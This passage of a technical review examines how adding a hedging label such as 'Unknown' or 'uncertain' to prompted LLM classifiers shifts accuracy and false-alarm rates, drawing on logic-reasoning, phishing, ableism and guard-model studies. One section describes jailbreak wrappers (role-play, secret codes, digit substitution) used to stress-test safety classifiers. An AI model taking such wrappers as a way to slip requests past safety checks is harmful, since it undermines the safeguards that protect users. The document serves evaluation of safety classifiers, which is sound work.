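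*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.661 gives a *k* of about 0.32. By this estimate, the model knew the answer in about a third of the cases where it said "Unknown", guessed correctly in another third, and guessed wrong in the rest. The estimate ranges from about 5% to 67% depending on the model and question set. The lowest is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where "Unknown" was most common. Its accuracy on the second attempt was 52.5%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

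Ling and colleagues describe 32% as a lower bound, but the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was 66% confident in the right answer to every question would get the same score, and "Unknown" could be its best choice if mistakes were serious enough. When Ling and colleagues removed an option for the second attempt, they also kept the earlier conversation, asked the model to pay more attention and said that the answer could be reasoned out. These changes may have helped some models solve questions that they could not have solved the first time.

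The original two-answer test provides a rough check without that help. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while "Unknown" took 34.5% of the answers. If the remaining answers changed little, the models had been right on about 57% of the questions they later declined. By the same formula, they knew the answers to only about 15% of those questions. The models were apparently close to guessing on most of the questions they declined.

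When the researchers asked the models to explain their "Unknown" answers, 94.6% to 100% of the explanations were that the question was unanswerable, and almost none were that it was too hard. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-knowledge. It could also be an ordinary mistake about logic, because someone who fails to find a proof can easily conclude that none exists.

FLD puzzles typically use nonsensical vocabulary, and one requires deciding whether "Kendra is presidential". When only "True" and "False" were available, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts and correctly answered "True". When "Unknown" was also available, it found that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps, and answered "Unknown" without checking whether other facts implied that step. If a prompt allows only "True" and "False", the model can assume that a proof or disproof exists, so it has reason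 to keep looking. Adding "Unknown" removes that assurance. In this example, the effect looks much like the effort-saving that Krosnick and colleagues described in people.

### The wording and position of the third answer

Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which are unrelated to the question, each changed the rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. In one response, the model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an option triggers the effect and that the option's meaning hardly matters.

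The prompts do not support so strong a claim. Even when the third answer was "Cerulean", the models were still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". "Cerulean" was the only answer left for "undetermined", so the models could work out its purpose. The experiment shows that a model can infer a label's meaning from the surrounding text, but not what would happen with a label that had no evident purpose.

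A related problem with the main comparison is that the three-answer prompt added "undetermined" to the instruction as well as "Unknown" to the list, while the two-answer prompt asked only whether the conclusion was true or false. The drop in accuracy is the combined effect of both changes. An operator who adds "uncertain" only to the label list is making a smaller change, which might have a smaller effect.

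The results suggest that replacing "uncertain" with a synonym is unlikely to help. They provide little evidence about "potentially harmful", which has a different meaning, or about listing several hedging labels together. Because the researchers always replaced one word with another, the test cannot distinguish Chow's rule from explanations in which each additional synonym draws more answers.

Other details of the prompt also had little effect. Moving "Unknown" to the first or second position changed its rate by at most 4.1 points, and using the letters A, B and C for the answers changed it by at most 6.3. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 0 to 2 increased the rate by up to 7.4 points.

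The models also chose "Unknown" fairly consistently. When the researchers repeated the questions that had received this answer, the models gave it again on all three attempts in 66.1% of cases. If every question had been equally likely to receive it, that would have happened about 8% of the time. This consistency rules out pure chance, but either a persistent bias or real difficulty with particular questions would produce it.

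### Reasoning traces and internal layers

Ling and colleagues propose that the models often work out the right answer in their reasoning and then give a different final answer. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and a smaller model, DeBERTa, judged whether that reasoning supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. Adding "Unknown" lowered the accuracy of the models' final answers by about 20 points but raised DeBERTa's error rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

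The difference is much less persuasive on the questions where the models chose "Unknown". DeBERTa found the right answer in 40.6% of the reasoning for those questions and the opposite answer in 37.4%. When it found either, it was right 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say that the reasoning alone cannot establish that the answer survived.

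The method also favours "True" or "False" over an undecided result. DeBERTa can process only short passages, so the researchers divided long reasoning into sections and used the verdict from the section with the strongest evidence for "True" or "False". If a model considered one side, found a gap in the argument and ended undecided, DeBERTa might still record the side it had considered.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the reasoning can be to score. A FOLIO question asks whether Jack is both a thing and an iPhone. The given facts imply that Jack is human, and one of them is that Jack is "either a human or a phone". GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count the reasoning as having reached "False", the official answer, but failing to prove a statement does not disprove it. The official answer requires reading "either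 a human or a phone" to mean that Jack can't be both. The model never took that step, so its final answer was consistent with its reasoning.

The researchers also examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model available at several stages of training. They used a logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. Adding "UNKNOWN" to the prompt made that word more likely relative to the other two answers, mostly in the last eight of the 33 layers. On a logarithmic scale, the average increase over those layers was 13.9 in a version trained on example instructions and responses, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version given only reinforcement learning after its basic training.

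An increase of this kind is hard to interpret, because the other prompt never mentions "UNKNOWN". Any model that follows instructions should assign the word a much higher probability once the prompt lists it, even if the model then uses it only when it is correct. The researchers also did not look for "True" or "False" in the middle layers, and they acknowledge that they inferred only indirectly that a correct answer was present there. The logit lens shows where the model's preference for the listed word appears, but not whether that preference displaced a correct answer.

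### Difficulty, training and model size

The models chose "Unknown" more often on FLD puzzles that required more steps (rank correlation 0.32), as we would expect if they were really uncertain. But the rate could exceed 20% even on easy puzzles of one to three steps.

Ling and colleagues studied the effect of training by comparing four sizes of the Gemma 4 model, each with and without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the two smaller models more accurate but also more likely to choose "Unknown" unnecessarily. On FLD, "Unknown" answers rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. The two larger models also became more accurate with tuning, but with a much smaller increase in "Unknown" answers.

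Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for declining to answer, whether the question is unanswerable or just too hard for the model. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data. The effect of size is also less settled than the Gemma results suggest, because the gap closed partly through the larger untuned models choosing "Unknown" more often. *Instruction Boundary* (2025), an earlier study by Ling, Tang and colleagues, cites evidence that larger models are more likely to answer "Unknown" when they should not. Operators using small, instruction-tuned models have the most reason to check for the problem, but larger models need checking too.

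### Why four-option questions show little effect

The same three commercial models rarely chose "Unknown" when Ling and colleagues added it as a fifth answer to four-choice exam questions on school science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. No model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average.

Difficulty alone cannot explain the contrast. GPT-5.4-nano answered 50.6% of the logical-reasoning exam questions correctly without the extra option, but chose "Unknown" for 5.6% of them once it was available. On FOLIO, where it had been right 84.2% of the time, it chose the third answer 22.2% of the time.

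Older models behaved similarly on multiple-choice questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, gave 17 models questions from five tasks, each with four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above". Neither added option was ever correct. No model chose "I don't know" more than 2.5% of the time or "None of the above" more than 1.1%, on average across the tasks.

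A model may rarely choose "I don't know" even when its answers are no more accurate than chance. Falcon-7B chose it only 0.05% of the time, but was correct on about 25% of the questions, the rate expected from random guessing among the four ordinary options. The method may have discouraged "I don't know" answers. The prompts included one to five worked examples, which presumably never used the extra options because those were never correct. The models also gave no reasoning, because the researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the six option letters.

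Worked examples in the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers "Unknown". In *Instruction Boundary*, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions whose correct answers could be "True", "False" or "Unknown". Adding examples raised its accuracy on the true and false questions from 21% to 99% and lowered its accuracy on the unknown ones from 76% to less than 1%. Overall accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 50%, so the examples had changed which answer the model favoured without making it much better at telling the questions apart.

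Leaving out the definitions of the answers also changed some models' accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63% to 12% on the true and false questions and rose from 27% to 70% on the unknown ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by about five points on both. These models are all old, but the results show that it is unsafe to assume one prompt's rate of "Unknown" will carry over to another.

Several things could explain why True/False questions are more vulnerable. "Undetermined" is a normal verdict on a logical argument, but an exam question almost always has its answer among the options, and models have presumably learned both conventions from human writing. With four specific options, a model can also rule out weak answers and choose the best of the rest without finding a complete proof. The number of options may contribute too, since partition dependence would give an added answer a larger starting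 share as the third option than as the fifth. But the difference between one-third and one-fifth is too small to explain the results on its own.

The True/False prompt also mentioned an undetermined answer, but the prompt for four-option questions only told the model to select one of the given options. Ling and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Changing "True" and "False" to letters left the logic questions otherwise the same. A better test would reduce the exam questions to two options, or add "undetermined" to their instructions, and see whether the model chose "Unknown" more often.

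### From logic questions to harmful messages

A harm classifier with a hedging label resembles the True/False test more than the exam questions, because it starts with two labels and the added one is itself a plausible verdict. Many prompts also explain when to use the hedging label. If this comparison holds, some benign messages will probably move to that label.

In a logic question, both "True" and "False" require proof, so a model that can prove neither defaults to "Unknown". A harm classifier, however, can default to "benign" when it finds no sign of harm. That should protect an ordinary question about treating a snake bite, but may give less protection to a request whose purpose is unclear. It may also fail if the prompt requires the model to establish that a request is benign, for example by asking it to be sure that nobody could misuse the answer.

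The two tasks also differ in how often a guess is right. Half of the logic conclusions were true, so a guess would be right half the time. If only 1% of messages are harmful, "benign" is right for 99% of the messages that give a classifier no evidence either way. Moving those messages to a hedging label would lose far more correct answers for each mistake it removed than in the logic test, where four correct answers were lost for every three mistakes. A model might avoid this if the prompt included the rate of harm, but prompts seldom do.

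None of the experiments above involved harmful content, and none told the models that one kind of mistake was worse than another. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the model of error penalties in the previous section predicts more hedging on benign messages, provided the penalty for hedging seems small. The 34.5% rate could therefore be too low for some safety prompts. It could also be too high for plainly benign messages that don't need a long chain of reasoning.

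"Potentially harmful" is also an accusation, unlike "Unknown". A model might avoid applying it to an innocent message, or apply it readily because almost anything could contribute to harm. Tests of neutral words cannot show which tendency is stronger. They are more relevant to "uncertain", although "Unknown" in the logic prompts meant that the given facts were insufficient, not that the model was unsure.

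Asking the classifier to reason before it answers may not solve the problem. Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning, but their True/False prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the models still chose "Unknown" for about a third of the questions. They did not test whether longer reasoning would reduce that share. Many safety classifiers return only a label, and these experiments did not measure how often the commercial models would choose "Unknown" when answering that way. Experiments that compare two labels with three on text that may be offensive, such as ableist remarks, are closer to the classifier's task.

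## Two labels against three on harmful and benign text

To test the effect of a hedging label directly, a study could run the same benign and harmful messages through two prompts that differ only in their lists of labels. Running one of the prompts twice would show how many answers change by chance.

Several studies of harmful text cover part of this comparison, but none gives the FPR of one model on the same benign inputs with and without a hedging label, so their evidence about the label's effect is indirect. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) compared two labels with three on remarks about autism but did not report an FPR. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) offered "uncertain" as a third label for websites and published all the counts, but it had no two-label version. Two benchmarks of prompted classifiers give FPRs for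 many models, but always with two labels.

### A third label for remarks about autism

Rizvi and colleagues asked four small open models whether sentences were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, in this case autistic people. The models were Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B, all now several generations old. In the first run, a model could answer 1 for ableist, 0 for not ableist, or −1 for a sentence that was unrelated or needed more context. In the second run, the models received the same sentences in a different order and could answer only 0 or 1.

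Llama-3 and Mistral gave nearly the same answers with and without the third label, −1. DeepSeek and Gemma-2 changed more, and were more likely to answer "not ableist" when −1 was unavailable. This means they had used −1 for sentences that they otherwise tended to call harmless. Operators worry about this kind of shift, but Rizvi and colleagues do not say how many sentences were involved.

The models' explanations suggest that they seldom used −1 to express suspicion. In one sentence, a person without a diagnosis says that autistic acquaintances see a resemblance. DeepSeek first answered −1, explaining that saying this isn't ableist, and in the second run answered 0, explaining that no ableism was present. Rizvi and colleagues checked 100 explanations and concluded that the models used −1 and 0 almost interchangeably. They write that labels or reasoning differed between runs for 20% of the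 sentences, and that only 0.055% of these cases involved different reasons for 0 and −1. The second figure can't be right as printed, because 0.055% of 20 sentences is far less than one. It may be a proportion of 0.055, or about one of the 20 sentences.

The definition of −1 makes this confusion easy because it covers both sentences that have nothing to do with autism and sentences that need more context. A sentence that has nothing to do with autism is also not ableist toward autistic people, so both −1 and 0 are correct for it. Only the need for more context resembles "uncertain". Counting every −1 as a flag would therefore create false alarms from sentences that the model had described as harmless, so lenient counting would suit this label better.

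Rizvi and colleagues also found that the models repeated their own answers more often under the two-label scheme, DeepSeek most of all. Part of that gain may be arithmetic, because a model choosing at random would repeat its answer half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. The models also ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so a few answers would probably have changed even with the same labels. In one unwelcome change, DeepSeek first labelled a question about practising magick while autistic "not ableist", then labelled it "ableist" when it had only two labels to choose from.

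The longer list also caused some confusion. DeepSeek occasionally gave answers that were not among the options, such as 0.5 for "undecided" and 8 for "incorrect", although −1 was available for undecided cases. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that two labels are enough for this task. That seems right for a third label that overlaps so heavily with "not ableist", but they did not test one that is closer to the harmful category, such as "potentially harmful".

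### "Uncertain" websites

Phishing sites imitate a company's website to steal passwords and other personal details. Ji and Kim collected 19,131 of them, along with 243 genuine sites, each belonging to a different brand. Six general models classified the sites as phishing, benign or uncertain, based on each site's address, a screenshot and a simplified version of its code. The published counts are enough to calculate both rates under both counting rules.

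| Model | Benign sites called "uncertain" | FPR, lenient | FPR, strict | Detection, lenient | Detection, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.2% | 2.9% | 25.1% | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Qwen | 30.9% | 1.2% | 32.1% | 65.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Janus | 50.6% | 0.8% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 43.2% | 39.5% | 82.7% | 47.2% | 47.5% |

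The counting rule changes which model looks better. GPT-4.1's false positive rate is less than half of Gemini's under lenient counting but more than twice Gemini's under strict counting. These models are no longer current, and the rates of "uncertain" range from zero to more than half, so no single figure here is a good guide to how another model would perform. But the table shows that a capable model can give a hedging label to more than a fifth of established brands' websites.

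Without a two-label run, we can't tell how many of the 54 benign sites that GPT-4.1 called uncertain would have been false alarms with only two labels. If the model behaved as Chow's rule predicts, its two-label false positive rate would be between 2.9% and 25.1%.

Among the sites that GPT-4.1 did not call phishing, it labeled 85% of the real phishing sites and 23% of the benign ones "uncertain". Strict counting therefore catches most of the phishing sites that the model would otherwise miss, but it produces many more false alarms when phishing is rare. If 1% of sites are phishing, each additional catch brings about 420 additional false alarms. DeepSeek-VL2, by contrast, was uncertain about 43% of the benign sites and only 0.3% of the phishing sites, so an "uncertain" from this model was practically a sign that the site was genuine.

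Ji and Kim also used Gemini to categorize the models' explanations for answering "uncertain." All 54 of GPT-4.1's explanations for giving that answer on benign sites mentioned insufficient information, and only one mentioned a suspicious address. By contrast, all seven explanations for calling a benign site phishing mentioned a suspicious address and a request for data. The model thus mostly used "uncertain" in its ordinary sense, for sites it had too little information to classify.

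Some of that information was missing because the researchers had stripped scripts, styling and external links from the code and shortened the longest pages. The models also had no access to security certificates. An operator who shortens long messages before classifying them could see the same kind of hedging, and more complete input might reduce it without any change to the labels.

### When a middle label counts as benign

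Researchers may also add a hedging label to try to reduce false alarms. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*, wanted to find malicious smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can move money. They observed that a model asked a yes-or-no question often called a harmless contract malicious if its logic was complicated or its security checks looked redundant. Their system, FinDet, replaces the yes-or-no question with four labels: adversarial, suspicion, uncertain and benign.

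The prompt defines each label. Of the two middle ones, "suspicion" means likely malicious, and "uncertain" is for a contract that "appears non-malicious but lacks enough evidence to be fully confident". The final step accordingly counts "suspicion" as malicious and "uncertain" as benign.

FinDet has the model rank all four labels by probability, and the ranks earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the order is uncertain, suspicion, benign, adversarial, the benign side ("uncertain" and "benign") gets 3 + 1 = 4 points and the malicious side gets 2, so the contract passes even though "benign" came third. Adding the points for related labels prevents "uncertain" from drawing support away from "benign", as it could under Luce's rule. FinDet repeats the ranking with six prompts, four of which contain a misleading hint, and gives more weight to the prompts that produce more decisive probabilities.

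FinDet detected 92.3% of malicious contracts and had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign contracts that pass) of 0.937, which implies an FPR of about 4.8%. It is unclear how much of this performance comes from the labels, because FinDet also translates the contracts into ordinary language, traces where the money goes and combines several answers, any of which could lower the FPR. Liu and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect some answers to move from "malicious" to a middle label, but the overall result cannot confirm that this happened.

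The longer list also did better in an older fact-checking experiment. *Global-Liar* (2024) compared the labels "true" and "false" with "true", "false" and "unclear" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Allowing only two answers lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, by an average of 32% for the GPT-3.5 models. The comparison left out statements that the models had labelled "unclear" when given three options, which favours the three-answer version.

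In the same experiment, a June version of GPT-4 did worse than the March version because it labeled many positive examples "unclear". A model update can therefore change how often a classifier answers "unclear", even if the prompt stays the same. Fact-checking differs from harm detection, though, because a false statement is not necessarily dangerous.

### "Inconclusive" as a failure to answer

A middle category in a results table is sometimes assigned by the scoring rule, not chosen by the model. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo 900 election-related texts and asked which of six manipulation techniques each one used: emotion, impersonation, polarization, trolling, conspiracy or discrediting. They describe "Inconclusive" as the model's response when it could not decide with confidence, but their basic prompt lists only the six techniques. Their scoring rule marked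 a text "Inconclusive" when none of six attempts produced a valid answer in the required format.

With the basic prompt, only 13 texts (1.4%) were inconclusive. Adding two worked examples for each technique raised the number to 476 (52.9%), and 337 of these were formatting problems. Some answers named a technique correctly but put "Classification:" in front of it, which the software could not read. The increase was therefore due much more to output format than to the model's caution. A third prompt, with fuller definitions, guiding questions and one example per technique, left 44 texts (4.9%) inconclusive.

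The prompt also had no label for a text that wasn't manipulative, so a model could classify such a text correctly only by giving an answer the prompt didn't allow. When GPT-4 Turbo read a sentence praising Tennessee for its innovation, some of its answers were "None" and "Not Applicable". Those are sensible answers to a neutral text, but the software treated them as errors. Other neutral texts did get a technique. For example, some attempts labelled an announcement about support for women and minorities in science "Impersonation".

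So Madhavan and colleagues did not test a hedging label. Their results are useful mainly as a warning to count unreadable answers separately from hedges. Unreadable answers also occur with much simpler prompts. When Mariaccia and colleagues asked for a 0 or a 1, every Llama model they tried failed to comply more than half the time, and they left those models out of their results. When an operator's software can't read an answer, it still has to block the message, pass it or try again. Blocking these messages would add false alarms that a published FPR may not include.

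### False alarms with two labels

The effect of a third label depends partly on how many false alarms a model raises with two. For the BELLS benchmark, Mariaccia and colleagues measured these false alarms in six general models in January and February 2025. With the labels 0 and 1, the FPR on 330 benign prompts was 0.7% for DeepSeek V3, 1.5% for GPT-4, 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.2% for Grok 2, 10.6% for Mistral Large and 11.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

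These rates have wide margins of error (6.7 percentage points either way for Gemini), and they depend on how the researchers chose the benign prompts. GPT-4 sorted the prompts first, and people then checked the ones it had labelled borderline or harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured GPT-4, since a prompt was more likely to be in the benign set if GPT-4 had labelled it benign. If another model flagged such a prompt, that counted as a false positive, even if a person might have agreed with the flag.

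*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, has a cleaner set of benign prompts. It tested 33 systems, including guard models and prompted general models. To test how systems classify user requests, it used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 benign ones on a wide range of everyday topics. Two authors approved every prompt. The general models all received the same short instruction to answer 1 if the prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign, and each model classified the whole set five times.

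Eight of the nine general models had an average FPR below 1%, and the ninth, the small model Ministral 3B, had 1.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the 300 benign prompts, although that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. GPT-5.2 flagged one, an FPR of 0.3%. Detection rates differed far more, from 61.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 93.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

Most of the models raised slightly fewer false alarms on a chatbot's answers than on users' requests. Eight of the nine flagged at most 0.2% of the benign answers, but Ministral 3B flagged 6.9%. The improvement since early 2025 probably comes from both better models and clearer benign prompts. The two benchmarks have no models or benign sets in common, so it is unknown how much each of these factors contributed.

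A low FPR on everyday requests doesn't guarantee a low one on other inputs. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, had 13 models label software as malicious or safe. The models caught most of the malicious software but often flagged safe software too, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

These scores come from only 10 malicious files and 93 safe ones. If a model catches all 10 malicious files and wrongly flags *n* safe ones, its F1 score is 20/(20 + *n*). A score of 0.40 would mean it wrongly flagged 30 of the 93 safe files, or 32%. This is only a rough guide, because Ryan and colleagues averaged the scores over several prompting methods and settings. Even so, some two-label classifiers raise many false alarms even though their prompts offer no hedging label.

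### Longer instructions with the same two labels

An operator who adds a "potentially harmful" label to a prompt will usually add a sentence or two to explain it, and the explanation alone could change the results. Waibl and colleagues compared three instructions, each allowing only the labels 0 and 1, on the 1,400 requests. The shortest was the instruction used in the main benchmark. A longer one described a content moderation system and asked whether answering the request would go against general usage policies. The longest added the 11 categories of harm. The table gives the share of all requests that each model classified correctly.

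| Model | Short instruction | Policy wording | Policy wording and harm categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.2's false positive rate was 0.0% with the short instruction, 0.0% with the policy wording and 0.3% with the categories added, so nearly all of its errors were misses. Based on the accuracy figures, it missed about 85, 195 and 140 of the 1,100 harmful requests, respectively, for detection rates of about 92%, 82% and 87%. The longer wording made the model more permissive without reducing false positives, since the rate was already 0.0% with the short instruction.

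Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, gained ten points with either longer instruction. It had flagged no benign prompts with the short instruction in the main benchmark, so the gain almost certainly came from flagging more harmful ones. The same wording can evidently make one model more likely to flag a prompt and another less likely.

Waibl and colleagues suggest that longer instructions may lead some models to overthink and excuse less explicit requests, but did not test this. They ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. GPT-5.2's detection rate with the short instruction, for example, was about 92% here but averaged 89.5% over the five later runs. The ten-point changes are too large to dismiss as chance.

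These results suggest that a comparison of two labels with three can mislead if other wording in the prompt also changes. Suppose an operator adds a hedging label and a paragraph of policy to GPT-5.2's prompt at the same time. The paragraph might make the model more permissive while the label leads it to call fewer messages "benign". The two effects could partly cancel, and the operator might conclude that the label has little effect. The extra word "undetermined" in Ling and colleagues' three-answer prompt is a milder case of the same problem.

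### Benign requests that look like attacks

Waibl and colleagues also used the same prompt and two labels to test benign requests inside jailbreak wrappers. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and a wrapper is the text or formatting used to do this, such as a role-play scenario, a secret code or letters replaced by digits. Because the requests themselves were harmless, any flag counted as a false positive.

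The table compares three sets of benign prompts for models that classified all of them. The second set consists of 100 ordinary requests, each in up to nine kinds of wrapper. The third comes from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

| Model | 300 plain requests | 899 wrapped requests | 210 WildJailbreak requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.5% | 10.6% | 29.5% |
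| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 7.4% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 7.4% |

GPT-5.2's false positive rate is about a hundred times as high on the WildJailbreak requests as on the plain ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a much lower rate than the other models on WildJailbreak but the highest rate on the wrapped requests, so models differ in which kinds of dangerous-looking requests they wrongly flag. These results come from one run and count a block by the provider's own safety system as a flag.

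Newer or larger models mostly produced fewer of these false positives. Averaged over three sets of wrapped prompts, the FPR was 25.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6, which detected about as many harmful requests. GPT-5.4 had a lower FPR than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also a lower detection rate (86.4% against 90.5%), as a higher flagging threshold would produce. On WildJailbreak alone, GPT-5.4's FPR was still 31.0%.

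Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what an operator wants to catch. Waibl and colleagues judge the request and ignore the wrapper, so by their standard a request for cooking tips in a secret code is benign. But an operator might want to know about anyone trying out jailbreaks. The label "suspicious" would then describe the coded request accurately, although the flag would be a false positive under strict counting.

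XSTest poses a different problem because the question itself is worded alarmingly, rather than placed in an alarming wrapper. A model could handle one well and the other badly, so the rates in the table are weak evidence of how it would label questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Rizvi and colleagues found that their four small models reacted to particular words. The models often labelled sentences containing "aspie" or "autie" as ableist, even when autistic people were using the words about themselves. They nearly always gave sentences with slurs the same label, including some in which the writer quoted a slur to object to it. But they passed sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness, which the human annotators considered ableist. A lower threshold would have added false alarms without necessarily catching ableist sentences that contained none of the words the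 models reacted to.

### Borderline messages and room for movement

Neither benchmark scores systems on borderline messages, where a hedging label seems most useful. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content from their sets of requests and answers. Mariaccia and colleagues collected 330 borderline prompts, including a question about the model's feelings on abortion and a rude one about people from Louisiana. They recorded how often each system flagged these prompts, as a sign of how conservative it was, but left them out of both the FPR and the overall score because people disagree about the right answer. That disagreement is also why an operator might want a label such as "controversial".

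Neither benchmark varied the label set for the general models. Waibl and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a middle label, but that label comes from its training, not from the prompt. Their figures still limit how much a hedging label in the prompt could change the number of false alarms. On the 300 plain requests, GPT-5.2 raised one false alarm. If a new label only moves messages out of the two existing ones, it could remove that false alarm under lenient counting or add up to 299 under strict counting. On the 210 WildJailbreak requests, GPT-5.2 raised 68 false alarms, so the same label could remove up to 68 or add up to 142.

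Testing only plain requests could therefore make a hedging label look worse than it is, because there would be almost no false alarms for it to prevent. If the operator's real traffic is mostly ordinary questions, a test on wrapped requests alone could make the label look better than it is, especially under lenient counting.

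## Safety models with a built-in middle label

Some guard models learn a middle label in training. Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, labels each text "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". Its strict mode counts "Controversial" as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe, which corresponds to strict and lenient counting. Both modes use the same labels, so any difference between their scores comes from the texts labelled "Controversial".

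### How Qwen3Guard learned "Controversial"

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses "Unsafe" for content that is harmful in most scenarios and "Controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context. People and models had labelled few texts "Controversial", so the Qwen Team assigned that label based on disagreements between models.

The team began with about 1.19 million prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe, many of them by a vote among several Qwen models. It split this data in two and trained two classifiers on the first half, one on a mix with extra safe examples and the other on a mix with extra unsafe ones. Both classifiers then labelled the second half, and the team marked a text "Controversial" if the two labels differed. The team repeated the procedure with the halves swapped, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

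The Qwen Team contradicts itself in describing the two mixes. It first observes that doubling the safe examples makes a classifier more permissive, but then writes that the classifier with extra safe examples was the strict one. One would expect the first result, so the second statement probably has the names reversed.

Changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples amounts to moving the classifier's threshold. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives a text a probability *p* of being unsafe, so the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Doubling the safe examples should halve those odds, so the classifier would flag only texts with *p* above 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples should double the odds and lower the threshold to 1/3. The two classifiers would disagree on texts with *p* between 1/3 and 2/3, which would be labeled "Controversial". These numbers are only an illustration,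 because the team tuned the real ratios on a validation set, but the result resembles the hedging interval derived from Chow's rule.

### Where each mode scores better

The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on some of the English benchmarks in the report.

| Benchmark | What the model classified | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
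| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | prompts | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | prompts | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | responses | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |

Loose mode is far better on ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, and on OpenAI's moderation set. Strict mode is far better on Aegis. The Qwen Team attributes this to the benchmarks' different policies, since Aegis's annotators labelled borderline prompts as unsafe more readily than OpenAI's did. The gaps are smaller for responses, where there is less to disagree about because there is an answer to read. The team suggests that some policies allow a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others block it before the chatbot answers.

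The headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the averages are 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of another guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The benefit of the middle label therefore depends on choosing the mode that suits the policy, and an operator without its own labelled examples might choose the wrong one.

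The choice of mode also matters more in some languages than in others. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, moving from strict to loose mode lowers the F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic.

### False alarms behind the F1 scores

The report plots precision and detection rates for four benchmarks but has no table of false-positive rates. F1 scores are a poor substitute, because F1 can rise even when most of the additional flags are false alarms. If *P* is the number of harmful texts, *F* the number of flags and *TP* the number of harmful texts flagged, then

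F1 = 2*TP* / (*P* + *F*).

Flagging *n* more texts, of which *a* are harmful, adds 2*a* to the numerator of F1 and *n* to its denominator. F1 therefore rises whenever *a*/*n* is more than half the old F1. On WildGuardTest, loose mode's F1 is 85.6, so strict mode scores higher as long as more than 43% of the "Controversial" prompts are harmful, even if most of them are false alarms.

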